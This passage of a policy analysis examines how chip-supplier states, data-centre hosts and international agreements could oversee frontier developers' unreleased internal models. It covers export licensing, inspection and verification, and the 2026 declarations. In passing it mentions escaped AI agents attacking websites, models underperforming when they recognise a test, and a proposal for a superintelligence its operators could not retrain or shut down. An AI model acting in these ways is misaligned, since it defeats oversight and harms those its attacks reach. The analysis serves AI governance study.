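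|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML, Netherlands | 100 percent | None |
| Mirrors for those machines | Zeiss, Germany | All of ASML's supply | None |
| Coating machines and light-sensitive chemicals | Japanese firms such as Tokyo Electron | Most of the world market | Limited |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix and Samsung, South Korea | 50 and 33 percent of revenue, second quarter of 2026 | Micron, with 18 percent |
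| Contract chip production | TSMC, Taiwan | 72.5 percent of revenue, second quarter of 2026 | Intel, and TSMC's own plants in Arizona |

The lithography figure comes from CIRSD, a think tank, and the memory shares from EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026) reports an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein that Samsung overtook SK hynix in HBM revenue in the third quarter. Which company leads does not affect the South Korean government's control, because it can license the exports of both.

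TSMC had a record 72.5 percent of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Its nearest rivals, Samsung and China's SMIC, had 5.9 and 5.4 percent. TSMC's share of AI processors is probably higher, because the 72.5 percent figure covers contract chipmaking of every kind. AI server chips are keeping its advanced production lines full (蘇, *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*, 2026).

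### How a safety condition on exports would work

A supplier state could impose a condition through export licensing, which governments already use for sensitive technology. Suppose South Korea wanted American developers to let inspectors test how well they contain their internal models:

1. South Korea requires a licence to export high-bandwidth memory.
2. SK hynix applies for one and names the processor company that is buying.
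3. The processor company promises to supply only data centres that accept the safety terms.
4. The data centres' owners pass the terms on to any developer that uses a large amount of computing power.
5. If a developer refuses the inspection, South Korea withholds further licences.

The condition would cover models the developer never intends to sell, because they run on the same processors as other models. It would also apply to developers with no customers in South Korea.

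But withholding a licence as a penalty would also hurt the processor company's other customers, because SK hynix doesn't make memory for one particular developer. South Korea would have to trust several companies to pass the terms along and report breaches truthfully. A Dutch condition would have to pass through one more company, since ASML sells its machines to chipmakers, not to the companies that design AI processors.

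### How long a shortage would take

Processors already in a data centre keep working after shipments stop. Companies replace their chips and servers every three to six years, according to the Carnegie Endowment paper *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026).

Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing power, adds 10 units a month and retires 1. Chipmakers are installing new lithography machines that will let it add 15 a month from the nineteenth month. Then a supplier state stops one of two exports:

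- **Lithography machines.** Chipmakers keep using the machines they have. A new machine takes 18 months to affect the developer, because workers must install it, make chips with it and put those chips into servers. The developer therefore carries on adding 10 units a month but never reaches 15.
- **Korean memory.** Existing stocks and half-finished servers last five months. After that, American memory lets the developer add 2 units a month.

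| | At the start | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 100 | 208 | 346 |
| No new lithography machines | 100 | 208 | 316 |
| No Korean memory | 100 | 152 | 164 |

Stopping shipments of the machines has no effect for a year and a half, and after two years the developer has only 9 percent less computing power than it planned. Stopping shipments of the memory works much faster, but a year later the developer still has about 50 percent more computing power than it had when the shipments stopped.

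The lags in the example are assumptions, but ASML has described a similar delay in the other direction. On its October 2025 results call, it said that AI investment takes time to become machine orders, and that most of the effect would come after 2026 (transcript in StatementDog, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, 2025).

If the Netherlands stopped maintenance of lithography machines as well as sales, chip production would begin to suffer much sooner, because the machines need regular servicing and spare parts. The supply of chips for phones, cars and hospital equipment would suffer too, which makes the threat hard to carry out.

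A shortage would therefore do more to slow the next, larger generation of models than to control the current one. A developer could keep running a model like the one behind the Hugging Face attack for years without new chips.

### Who would suffer first

A Dutch stoppage would first hurt chipmakers, mostly in Taiwan and South Korea, whose governments the Netherlands would want as partners. Intel is also exposed. It is the first company to ship logic chips in high volume made with ASML's newest type of machine, according to LaPedus's *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*.

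A Korean stoppage would first affect the companies that assemble processors and memory into finished parts. Some of them are in other countries without frontier developers. Malaysia, for example, received 22 percent of South Korea's high-bandwidth memory exports in September, according to 권.

The cost to South Korea's own companies might be lower than it looks if the government restricted only high-bandwidth memory, because they could make ordinary memory instead. SK hynix switched some of its capacity this way when its newest product ran late this year. Revenue from the main type of ordinary memory used in computers and servers rose 500 percent in a year, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). Even so, SK hynix would be breaking promises to some of its best customers, 14 of which have long-term agreements with it, according to Hsiao's *SK Hynix's record quarter* (2026).

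The shortage would probably affect an AI company's internal research last. Leicht points out in *Cut Off* that developers already reduce what they offer when computing power runs short. If the developer in the example needed 40 units for research, it could keep all 40 by serving fewer customers. Residents of the supplier state might then lose access to AI while the model that worried their government kept running.

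### What limits the suppliers

#### American rules on foreign equipment

The United States claims authority over some of the same goods. Brookings notes that US foreign direct product rules cover certain chipmaking equipment made abroad with American technology. The US government can therefore forbid a Dutch company to sell such equipment in certain places, even if the Dutch government has no objection.

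The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would go further. It would bar ASML from selling or servicing machines in China, putting up to $9 billion of sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Allies would have to tighten their own controls or face American restrictions on their companies.

The Dutch government considers the bill's reach unacceptable between partners, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. Ma (2026), in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*, an article in China's state-run Global Times, relays reports by Bloomberg and Reuters that the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, is working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop the bill. If it passes, the government reportedly plans to ask Washington not to enforce it and to consider countermeasures with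 the EU. In early December the Dutch parliament also wrote to Congress, arguing that the bill could undermine the technological advantage it is meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

The Netherlands is willing to argue with the United States over ASML, but it does so for the right to sell more machines. A safety condition would require it to put sales at risk, and ASML, its largest company, would probably oppose it.

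#### Security dependence and retaliation

Taiwan and South Korea are the suppliers with the most immediate leverage, but they are among the least able to use it because Taiwan relies on the United States for weapons and South Korea hosts American troops. Neither is likely to withhold chips or memory over a laboratory's safety practices unless it thinks the danger is extreme.

The United States could also retaliate without changing its military ties. Brookings expects that even a cooperative effort by these countries to build their own AI capacity could provoke tariffs on semiconductors, licence conditions on advanced processors, or stricter terms in cloud contracts. The June order to Anthropic showed how quickly Washington can cut off foreigners' access to models. A country that directly threatened to restrict its exports would probably face a response at least as strong.

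Brookings therefore opposes using these positions in the supply chain as "instruments of pressure". It thinks both sides have a reason to show restraint because they depend on each other, and that threats would cause the confrontation these countries want to avoid.

#### Substitution

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), by Amadori and colleagues, accepts that Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay AI programmes, but expects the superpowers to build their own supply chains within "a handful of years".

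China's experience supports both parts of that forecast. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that in 2025 China made only 1 to 4 percent as many AI chips as the United States. Export controls have contributed to that gap, but Chinese developers still train strong models. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that hardware controls alone won't keep China from advanced AI.

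The United States would start from a better position than China did because it already has Micron, Intel and TSMC's Arizona plants. But it couldn't replace foreign suppliers quickly. Most of the large new memory plants won't begin production until 2028, according to iFeng (凤凰网), and no American company makes a substitute for ASML's most advanced machines.

The delay from a new Dutch condition would also hurt American developers much more than Chinese ones, because ASML already faces restrictions on what it can sell to China. American officials would see this as help for China.

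#### The need to act together

A supplier that acts alone loses business to its competitors and faces retaliation alone. Losing business is a bigger problem for South Korea than for the Netherlands, because memory buyers can turn to Micron.

guywj, in *The Future’s Not Set*, describes a proposal that Judith Dada made in The Economist after the June order. Countries would pool what each of them controls, including Dutch machines, Korean memory, Japanese equipment, and Canadian and Norwegian energy. Dada's aim is access to American models, but a group that wanted safety inspections would need the same kind of partnership.

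The United States could try to divide such a group by offering one member a better deal. It also leads Pax Silica, a supply-chain initiative with 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. In August, Reuters reported on a draft American letter that would bar recipients from also belonging to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. Brookings notes that Reuters could not establish whether or when the State Department would send it. If the United States took that position, chip suppliers that made a separate agreement with each other could lose their place in Pax Silica.

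### Data centres in countries without a frontier developer

A country that hosts a data centre has much more direct control than a country that makes a component. The host's officials can enter the building, question staff, seize equipment and have the power cut off without the permission of the developer's home state.

This matters for unreleased models because a host could regulate what happens on the computers, whoever the customers are. The EU AI Act doesn't do this, since none of its main triggers is the location of the hardware. A host could pass a separate law that required a licence for any training run above a certain size and for any internal use of the resulting model. To get the licence, the developer might have to:

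- state who can use the model and what tools it can reach
- show that test environments have no route to the internet
- keep records that inspectors can read
- give the data centre's operator a way to shut the model down without the developer's help

An inspector walking through a data centre cannot see what a model is doing on the servers. The host would therefore need access to software and records, or a way to verify the work through the chips themselves.

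American law could conflict with a host country's inspection requirements. If Washington barred foreign nationals from an internal model, as it did with two of Anthropic's models in June, a company might be unable to admit the host's inspectors without breaking US law.

#### How much computing power this covers

These countries have very little of the world's AI computing power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated that in 2025 the United States had around 75 percent, China 14 percent and the EU less than 5 percent. They found no major AI chip cluster publicly known to be operating in Australia, Italy or South Korea. All the large sites reported in Europe appear to have less computing power combined than a single site Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana.

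France and Australia have plans for data centres that would draw a gigawatt of power, about the output of a nuclear plant, and OpenAI plans a large site in the United Arab Emirates. In July the European Commission invited bids for up to seven "AI gigafactories", with up to €10 billion of public money. But a data centre in Europe gives Europe no control over a frontier developer that doesn't use it.

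A small share can still be useful in negotiations. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that even a single-digit share of the world's supply would probably be enough to impose real costs if its hosts could credibly take it offline.

#### Whether the work would move

A developer can copy a model to another country over the internet far more easily than it can move a data centre. If a host country imposed strict rules on training, the developer could train in Texas instead and use the foreign site to serve nearby customers. That service is more likely to stay in the host country, because some customers want computers close by. Internal research most needs supervision, but it would be the easiest work to move because it doesn't have to be near customers.

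A developer can leave a data centre only if another one has room. *Cut Off* describes computing power as so scarce this spring that Anthropic was seeking space in other companies' data centres, including one run by its rival xAI. A host has more influence over a developer during such a shortage.

New projects are easier to redirect. The Carnegie model estimates how long a large data centre takes to go from approval to operation, and what a delay costs.

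| Country | Months from approval to first operation |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 |
| United States | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 34 |
| South Korea | 40 |
| Germany | 42 |

A year's delay to a typical 100-megawatt data centre in the United States costs about $550 million of a lifetime value of roughly $10 billion. A safety licence that held up a new site for three months would cost the owner $178 million, a little under 2 percent of that value. Germany's slow approvals and grid connections cost much more, so a host country could probably add a quick safety review without driving investors away, particularly if it sped up the rest of the process.

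A host country could reduce the cost further by licensing each use of a data centre rather than the data centre itself. The same computers could then earn money serving customers while officials examined an internal model. The developer would still lose research time, which could be reason enough to run the model elsewhere.

Hosting also creates a security risk, because a data centre that holds a frontier model's weights is a target for thieves. Leicht warns that many countries haven't begun to think about securing their data centres. A country that invited developers in to gain control over them would have to protect their models' weights.

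### Three strategies for using the leverage

Writers who want these countries to use their supply position disagree about what to ask for.

#### Leicht: computing capacity in exchange for access

Leicht worries most that frontier AI will become scarce and countries outside the United States will be left without it. He expects security fears, a lack of computing power and political interference from Washington to restrict access. In *Import Imperatives*, he seeks a reliable way to import AI rather than a national frontier model.

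He proposes that allied countries offer American companies cheap or guaranteed energy for data centres. In return, the companies would sign contracts promising always to supply their most capable models. A company that broke its promise would lose the electricity for an expensive data centre. If the US government ordered a company to stop supplying, it would anger American businesses with money at stake. According to Chatham House, the United Arab Emirates has already made a similar bargain, using its capital and energy to obtain a large data centre and access to advanced models.

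This strategy addresses economic exclusion and the danger of facing cyberattacks without the best defences. It isn't meant to prevent loss of control. Leicht wants data centres built faster and asks people who oppose this on safety grounds to reconsider. He has described export controls on ASML's machines as an appealing "desperation move" for countries that AI has left behind, and considers such a move one of the dangers he wants to avoid.

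#### Forethought: help in exchange for binding assurances

A plan published by Forethought, a research organisation, is based on a more extreme forecast, in which American companies will probably build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything). The United States could then dominate every other country. But it needs allies to stay ahead of China, so the plan is for them to help and to demand something lasting in return.

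The allies would first demand access to frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies. To make the demand credible, they should be prepared to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Later, they might demand "kill switches" that would let them destroy American data centres if the United States broke the deal.

If the United States still seemed likely to achieve total dominance, the allies would ask for a pause. They would also ask that any superintelligence be designed to refuse to help crush other countries, even if the American government ordered it to.

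The plan mostly addresses the risk of economic and military domination. The pause could reduce the risk of losing control, but Forethought treats it as a stopgap and expects that the United States might refuse it. The later demand could increase that risk. For the promise to be binding, Americans must be unable to retrain the system, switch it off or replace it with an obedient one. Forethought acknowledges that this might look "insane" to the United States. It would mean deliberately building an AI system that its operators couldn't correct, and relying on its designers to have got its goals right.

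Threatening to supply China has a similar problem. The threat might win better terms from Washington, but carrying it out would strengthen a second group of frontier developers and make the race closer.

#### Amadori and colleagues: a coalition to stop superintelligence

Amadori and colleagues object to any reliance on a powerful ally, a strategy they call the "Vassal's Wager" in their summary of the 2025 paper. For the strategy to work, the ally has to win the race, avoid a major war, keep control of its AI and then choose to respect the smaller country's independence. The smaller country's loyalty does not make the ally more likely to keep control of its AI.

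*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a treaty that countries could begin without a superpower's agreement. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and stop buying AI services from them. If a country carried out more dangerous research, members would jointly increase the penalties, from stricter export controls to sanctions and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right to use force in self-defence.

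The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's GDP and 20 percent of its population, so that no small group would face retaliation alone. The EU has a little under a fifth of world GDP but only about 6 percent of the population, so it would need a populous partner such as India. The threshold doesn't measure control over chips, so a coalition could meet it without Taiwan or South Korea and have much less influence over AI hardware than its size suggested.

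Of the three strategies, only this one makes preventing loss of control a central aim. It is also meant to prevent domination by a single power. It requires far more than a safety inspection, and members would have to make enormous sacrifices to address a danger that many of their governments don't yet take seriously.

Amadori and colleagues recognise that timing is another weakness. A superpower that believes superintelligence is close may accept even total isolation for a few years in the hope of winning everything. The supply-chain delay makes this worse, because a country could finish the work with chips it already had. The coalition would then have to choose between giving up and using force against a nuclear power.

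| Strategy | What the countries offer or threaten | What they want | Main danger it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leicht | Data centres and energy, which they can cut off if a company breaks its contract | Guaranteed access to frontier AI | Economic exclusion and weak defences |
| Forethought | Chips and political support, with a threat to supply China | Access, then superintelligence that won't help dominate them | Economic and military domination |
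| Amadori and colleagues | Joint export controls and rising penalties | An end to superintelligence development | Loss of control and domination by one power |

These aims compete, since a country that has promised its energy or chips in return for access can't easily threaten to withhold them over safety. But a host government could ask for both access and safety commitments in the same contract while it still has land and power that developers want. Leicht's penalty of leaving a data centre without power would work as well against a company that hid an escaped agent as against one that withheld its latest model. The government might have to accept somewhat worse terms on access, and its inspectors would see only the work that the company chose to do there.

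## Agreements between governments on internal AI development

A host country can inspect only the data centres on its own territory, and most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States and China. Those two governments could order their developers to report on unreleased models, admit inspectors or stop developing them. An agreement with them could therefore do more about unreleased models than any EU or South Korean rule. Governments and the UN took several steps towards such an agreement in autumn 2026 but have not yet produced a treaty.

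### What an agreement would have to contain

An agreement that covers unreleased models would need to include at least four duties: to report large training runs and powerful models in internal use, to alert states that an incident might affect, to allow outside inspection, and to stop at a shared threshold. Governments could check compliance through records of computing use, site visits and reports from staff. These checks all work better for training than for internal use.

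#### Notice of training and internal use

Before starting a very large training run, a developer would tell its government, which would tell the other members. The developer would also give notice before its staff began using any model above an agreed level of capability. The first notice alone wouldn't show how the developer planned to use the model or what abilities later training would add.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes controls modelled on those governments use for nuclear technology. Companies would give notice of large training runs. Later they might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, and eventually they might need approval. To find undeclared runs, auditors would receive anonymised reports on how the largest data centres use their chips, and could send cryptographic challenges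 to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be in use for an undeclared run.

The auditors would learn whether a chip was busy, but not what it was computing. This protects the company's secrets but makes the method much weaker at detecting internal use of a model. Suppose a company has a million chips, and auditors can always recognise one doing undeclared work. A secret training run takes up 100,000 chips for three months, while running a finished model for the company's researchers takes up 2,000. Fifty random checks would miss the training run about 0.5 percent of the time and the internal use about 90 percent of the time. The auditors would need about 1,500 checks for a 95 percent chance of finding the internal use.

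Inspectors could do more checks, but a processor running a model for staff would look the same to them as one running it for customers. They would need records of which models staff use and for what, and would have to trust that the company hadn't left a model out. Employees are a useful check, because a company can't easily hide a model that hundreds of them use, but only a small number of OpenAI's staff used the research model behind the Hugging Face attack.

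Belfield assumes that progress will continue to depend on enormous amounts of computing power. He accepts that his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly or companies learned to spread training across many sites.

#### Incident alerts

Nuclear safety offers a precedent. Five months after the Chernobyl accident of April 1986, governments adopted a convention on early notification. It requires a state where a nuclear accident happens to warn, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), any other state the radiation may reach.

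Instruments in Sweden detected the radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet government announced the accident. An AI incident may leave evidence that does not show who caused it, as the Hugging Face break-in did. A foreign government might then not know which state should have alerted it.

The agreement would also need a broader definition of an incident than most national rules have. Schwab and colleagues found three gaps in the jurisdictions they studied: the rules don't count related incidents together when each is too small to report alone, don't require reports of near misses, and don't let anyone escalate a case on the grounds that the harm would be irreversible. Other researchers had already noticed these gaps when comparing California's law with the EU AI Act. A duty to report near misses could have covered the early signs that an OpenAI team noticed in May.

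Members could check alerts by comparing victims' reports in one country with developers' reports in another. American state laws already require some reports from developers, though mostly not to foreign governments. Incidents that neither the victim nor the developer noticed would stay hidden, as Anthropic's did at first.

#### Outside inspection

Inspectors could check whether test environments are really closed, who can give an internal model new permissions, and whether the chips on site match the company's usage reports. Belfield also suggests that they check the chips for tampering.

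For decades the IAEA mostly checked nuclear material that governments had declared, and it missed Iraq's secret weapons programme, which came to light after the 1991 Gulf War. An undeclared AI model would be harder to find than an enrichment plant because it is a set of files that a company could rename, encrypt or move to another data centre before inspectors arrived.

Governments would also disagree about who the inspectors should be. American and Chinese developers would not want officials from each other's countries to have access to their weights. A neutral body could run agreed tests on a developer's own computers and take away only the results. But it would depend on the developer to connect it to the right model, unless an employee could tell the inspectors that a more capable one existed.

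#### A threshold for stopping

Governments often use computing power to decide which models to examine because, as Belfield notes, people often learn what a model can do only after training. Computing power is too crude a measure for deciding when a developer should stop. An agreement could instead specify a test result, such as a model completing a set of AI research projects without human help. A developer whose model reached that result would pause further training and internal use until the member governments had met.

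Independent testers could measure this, but a developer might give them a weaker version, and a model might perform below its ability if it recognised the test. A pause would also be hard to confirm. If the company in the example stopped its training run, 100,000 processors would fall idle or switch to other work, which usage records might show. If it stopped using the model internally, it would free only 2,000 processors, which could be serving customers an hour later. A rival government would see almost no difference and would have reason to fear that the developer had carried on.

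### What governments proposed in 2026

| Initiative | Who has joined | Whether it binds | Internal use or development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September | Leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission | No | Refers to the pace of development but not to internal use |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Nine states and nine companies on the list of 10 November | No | Mentions both |
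| UN Secretary-General's call, 23 November | Nobody yet, as it is a request to start talks | No | Covers "advanced AI models" without mentioning internal use |
| Manchester Compact, announced 30 November | Nobody yet, as Britain still has to propose it to the G20 | No | Responds to the danger of AI that builds itself, but doesn't mention internal use |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September | The United States and China | No treaty announced | Unclear |

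#### The Paris Call

The Paris Call is the only initiative in the table that expressly covers internal use. In its text, published as the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), frontier developers promise fail-safe mechanisms that can shut down their models, including "during training and internal use". The promise covers only operations "within their control", which seems to leave out a stolen or escaped copy. The text doesn't specify when a developer must use the mechanisms or who should check that they work.

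The other commitments are weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Signatories "recognize the value" of sharing information about serious incidents and early warning signs, and of exploring whether a new mechanism for sharing it would help. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA considers the Call too weak. The criticism is fair, since the text sets no deadlines or penalties. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic have now accepted in writing that their safety commitments extend to models they use in-house.

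Published counts of the signatories differ because the Call is still open. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies on the first day. The Dutch list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but omits the company Sakana AI. The United States, China and Google are on neither list. The wording also varies slightly, as the Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification among the urgent priorities and the Canadian version does not.

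allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that by 23 November the French president, Emmanuel Macron, counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. Macron also wants to make agreement with the Call's principles a condition of market access. Before selling anything in France, Google, for example, might then have to promise that it could shut down its internal models. Much like a company-based rule, this condition would use market access to regulate internal deployment, and it would have the same limits.

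#### The September call and the UN

Governments had gone further on one point in September, when the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". A model can cross such a threshold long before anyone sells it. But convening governments would not stop the developer, and none of the 20 countries whose leaders signed the call hosts a frontier developer. The leaders also asked for mandatory "pre-deployment" testing, which a company could interpret as testing before public release.

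António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wants member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he asked for independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) adds that he told the Security Council a day later that the framework should include common ways to evaluate and verify risks. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to do most of the negotiating.

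Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, hosted the summit where Guterres made his proposal. She wants small states to buy a model only if they can cut off access to it in an emergency. That could protect Barbados from a product it had bought, but it would have no effect on a model that runs only in California.

#### The Manchester Compact and the US–China channel

Britain hopes to agree the Manchester Compact while it leads the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve the public and be kept from bad actors.

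The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, is particularly worried about AI that improves itself with little or no human involvement. Most of that self-improvement would happen inside a company, so an agreement limited to released products wouldn't cover it. The G20 is a more promising forum than Paris was because the United States and China are both members, but its members decide by consensus and their declarations don't bind them. The AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

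The United States and China also have their own forum, the only one of the five initiatives that both home states have joined. Axios reported in September that they had agreed to a dialogue on AI, and the US government announced a channel for AI incidents. President Trump said in November that he and President Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. The channel could stop one government from mistaking an escaped agent for a deliberate attack by the other. It would help a third country only if one of the two governments passed the warning on.

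| Initiative | Notice | Incident alerts | Outside inspection | Threshold for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control | None | Shared reporting of serious incidents | Independent evaluators with "sufficient access" | States meet, with no duty to stop |
| Paris Call | Disclosure of capabilities and risks, with no set timing | Signatories will explore a mechanism | Evaluation "where appropriate" | Ability to shut down, with no trigger |
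| UN call | "Basic transparency requirements" | Openness about incidents and near misses | Independent evaluation and oversight | None |
| Manchester Compact | Developers open about what they know | Quick reporting | Checks by independent experts | Ability to step in, with no trigger |
| US–China | No details | A channel between the two governments | No details | No details |

Every initiative addresses incidents, and governments can share information about these without restricting their own companies. None expressly requires notice of internal use or requires a developer to stop at an agreed level of capability.

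### The duty to prevent serious harm abroad

Home states already have a duty under customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow as law, to take due care to prevent activities on their territory from causing serious harm in other countries. In the best-known early case, a tribunal in 1941 held Canada responsible for fumes from a private smelter that had damaged land across the American border. A state must take reasonable precautions, and more of them when the danger is greater, but it doesn't break the rule merely because harm occurs. For AI, this duty would probably require the United States to supervise its developers, to make them assess risks to people abroad, to act on signs of poor containment and to warn countries in danger, whether or not anyone sells the model. However, most of the case law concerns pollution, and states disagree about how the duty applies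 to harm over computer networks. The duty is also hard to enforce before harm occurs. A worried government would have to show that the precautions were inadequate, although a foreign company would hold most of the evidence. The government would also need a court to hear the case, and neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice.

### Whether coordination needs a crisis first

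Chatham House, the British think tank, doubts that governments will coordinate properly until there has been an AI crisis that crosses borders. As Schwab and colleagues summarise the argument, private companies hold the information about what models can do, rivalry between states rules out binding commitments, and international institutions lack enforcement powers. Even after such a crisis, coordination would be feasible only where governments can build on existing institutions.

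Chernobyl fits this account well, since the accident led to a convention within months and the IAEA already existed to run it. The events of 2026 also fit, since that summer's incidents led to several declarations by the end of November but evidently didn't frighten governments enough for them to make binding promises.

But the IAEA was available in 1986 because governments had founded it in 1957. Schwab and colleagues argue that states without frontier developers can prepare what a binding treaty would need. They could agree on a common form for incident reports, train evaluators, compare test methods and practise inspections at their own data centres, all without the United States or China signing on. Belfield's route to an international AI agency also starts with a network of national institutes that test models, and it ends with trial inspections of data centres.

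Some of these arrangements could be useful immediately. An AI agent broke into an Australian government website this year, and OpenAI's models targeted a German one. If the two governments routinely shared technical traces of such attacks, they might recognise when the same agents were responsible before the developer told them, though they would still need the developer to confirm it.

Hodes expects "convergence through practice", in which voluntary commitments gradually become shared assessments and standards that companies treat much like regulation. This seems plausible for testing and incident reports, which developers already produce, but less so for a pause, because a company that stops alone falls behind its rivals.

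Waiting for a crisis is a particularly poor plan for loss of control, because the crisis that persuades governments to act might be irreversible. The smaller states can shorten the delay between a crisis and a working treaty. But they can't force the United States or China to accept inspectors before a crisis, so they would need to offer something both countries want.

### Making chip supply depend on joining

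Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its oversight of frontier AI. Each member could likewise refuse large numbers of chips to any domestic company that rejected oversight.

Each advanced chip would have a unique number in a registry, and owners would record every transfer. Auditors would check randomly chosen chips, and chips might later include features that help with verification. This should be easier than controlling nuclear equipment. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item that nuclear suppliers control, but only one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain.

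Like a safety condition on exports, the scheme would cover developers whether or not they sold their models. It would be a weaker incentive for the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. Belfield builds on existing export controls, which the United States leads, so the United States would be helping to set the conditions for a reward it largely controls. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could insist on certifying the United States too, but they would risk retaliation. China makes some of its own chips and might accept a smaller supply rather than admit foreign inspectors.

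The countries with the most to gain from certification would often have no frontier developer to oversee. Kenya, for example, might have to set up a frontier AI regime before it could import chips for ordinary uses. An exemption for small purchases would avoid this without much risk.

Certification would also have to cover internal use. Belfield's domestic rules include risk assessments before training and a decision by regulators before deployment. If a country interpreted "deployment" as public release only, it could qualify for chips while its developers used dangerous models in-house. The agreement would therefore need to require separate notice and testing at the start of internal use.

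Belfield also suggests that the United States and its allies could train frontier models together, in a public-private project with strict security. Allied governments might then learn about an unreleased model because they helped build it, without having to prove that it had reached their markets. They would need a say in how the project used its models, since a partner that only contributed money or chips might learn little more than a customer. Countries outside the project would know no more than they do now, and would be dealing with a group of governments instead of a company.
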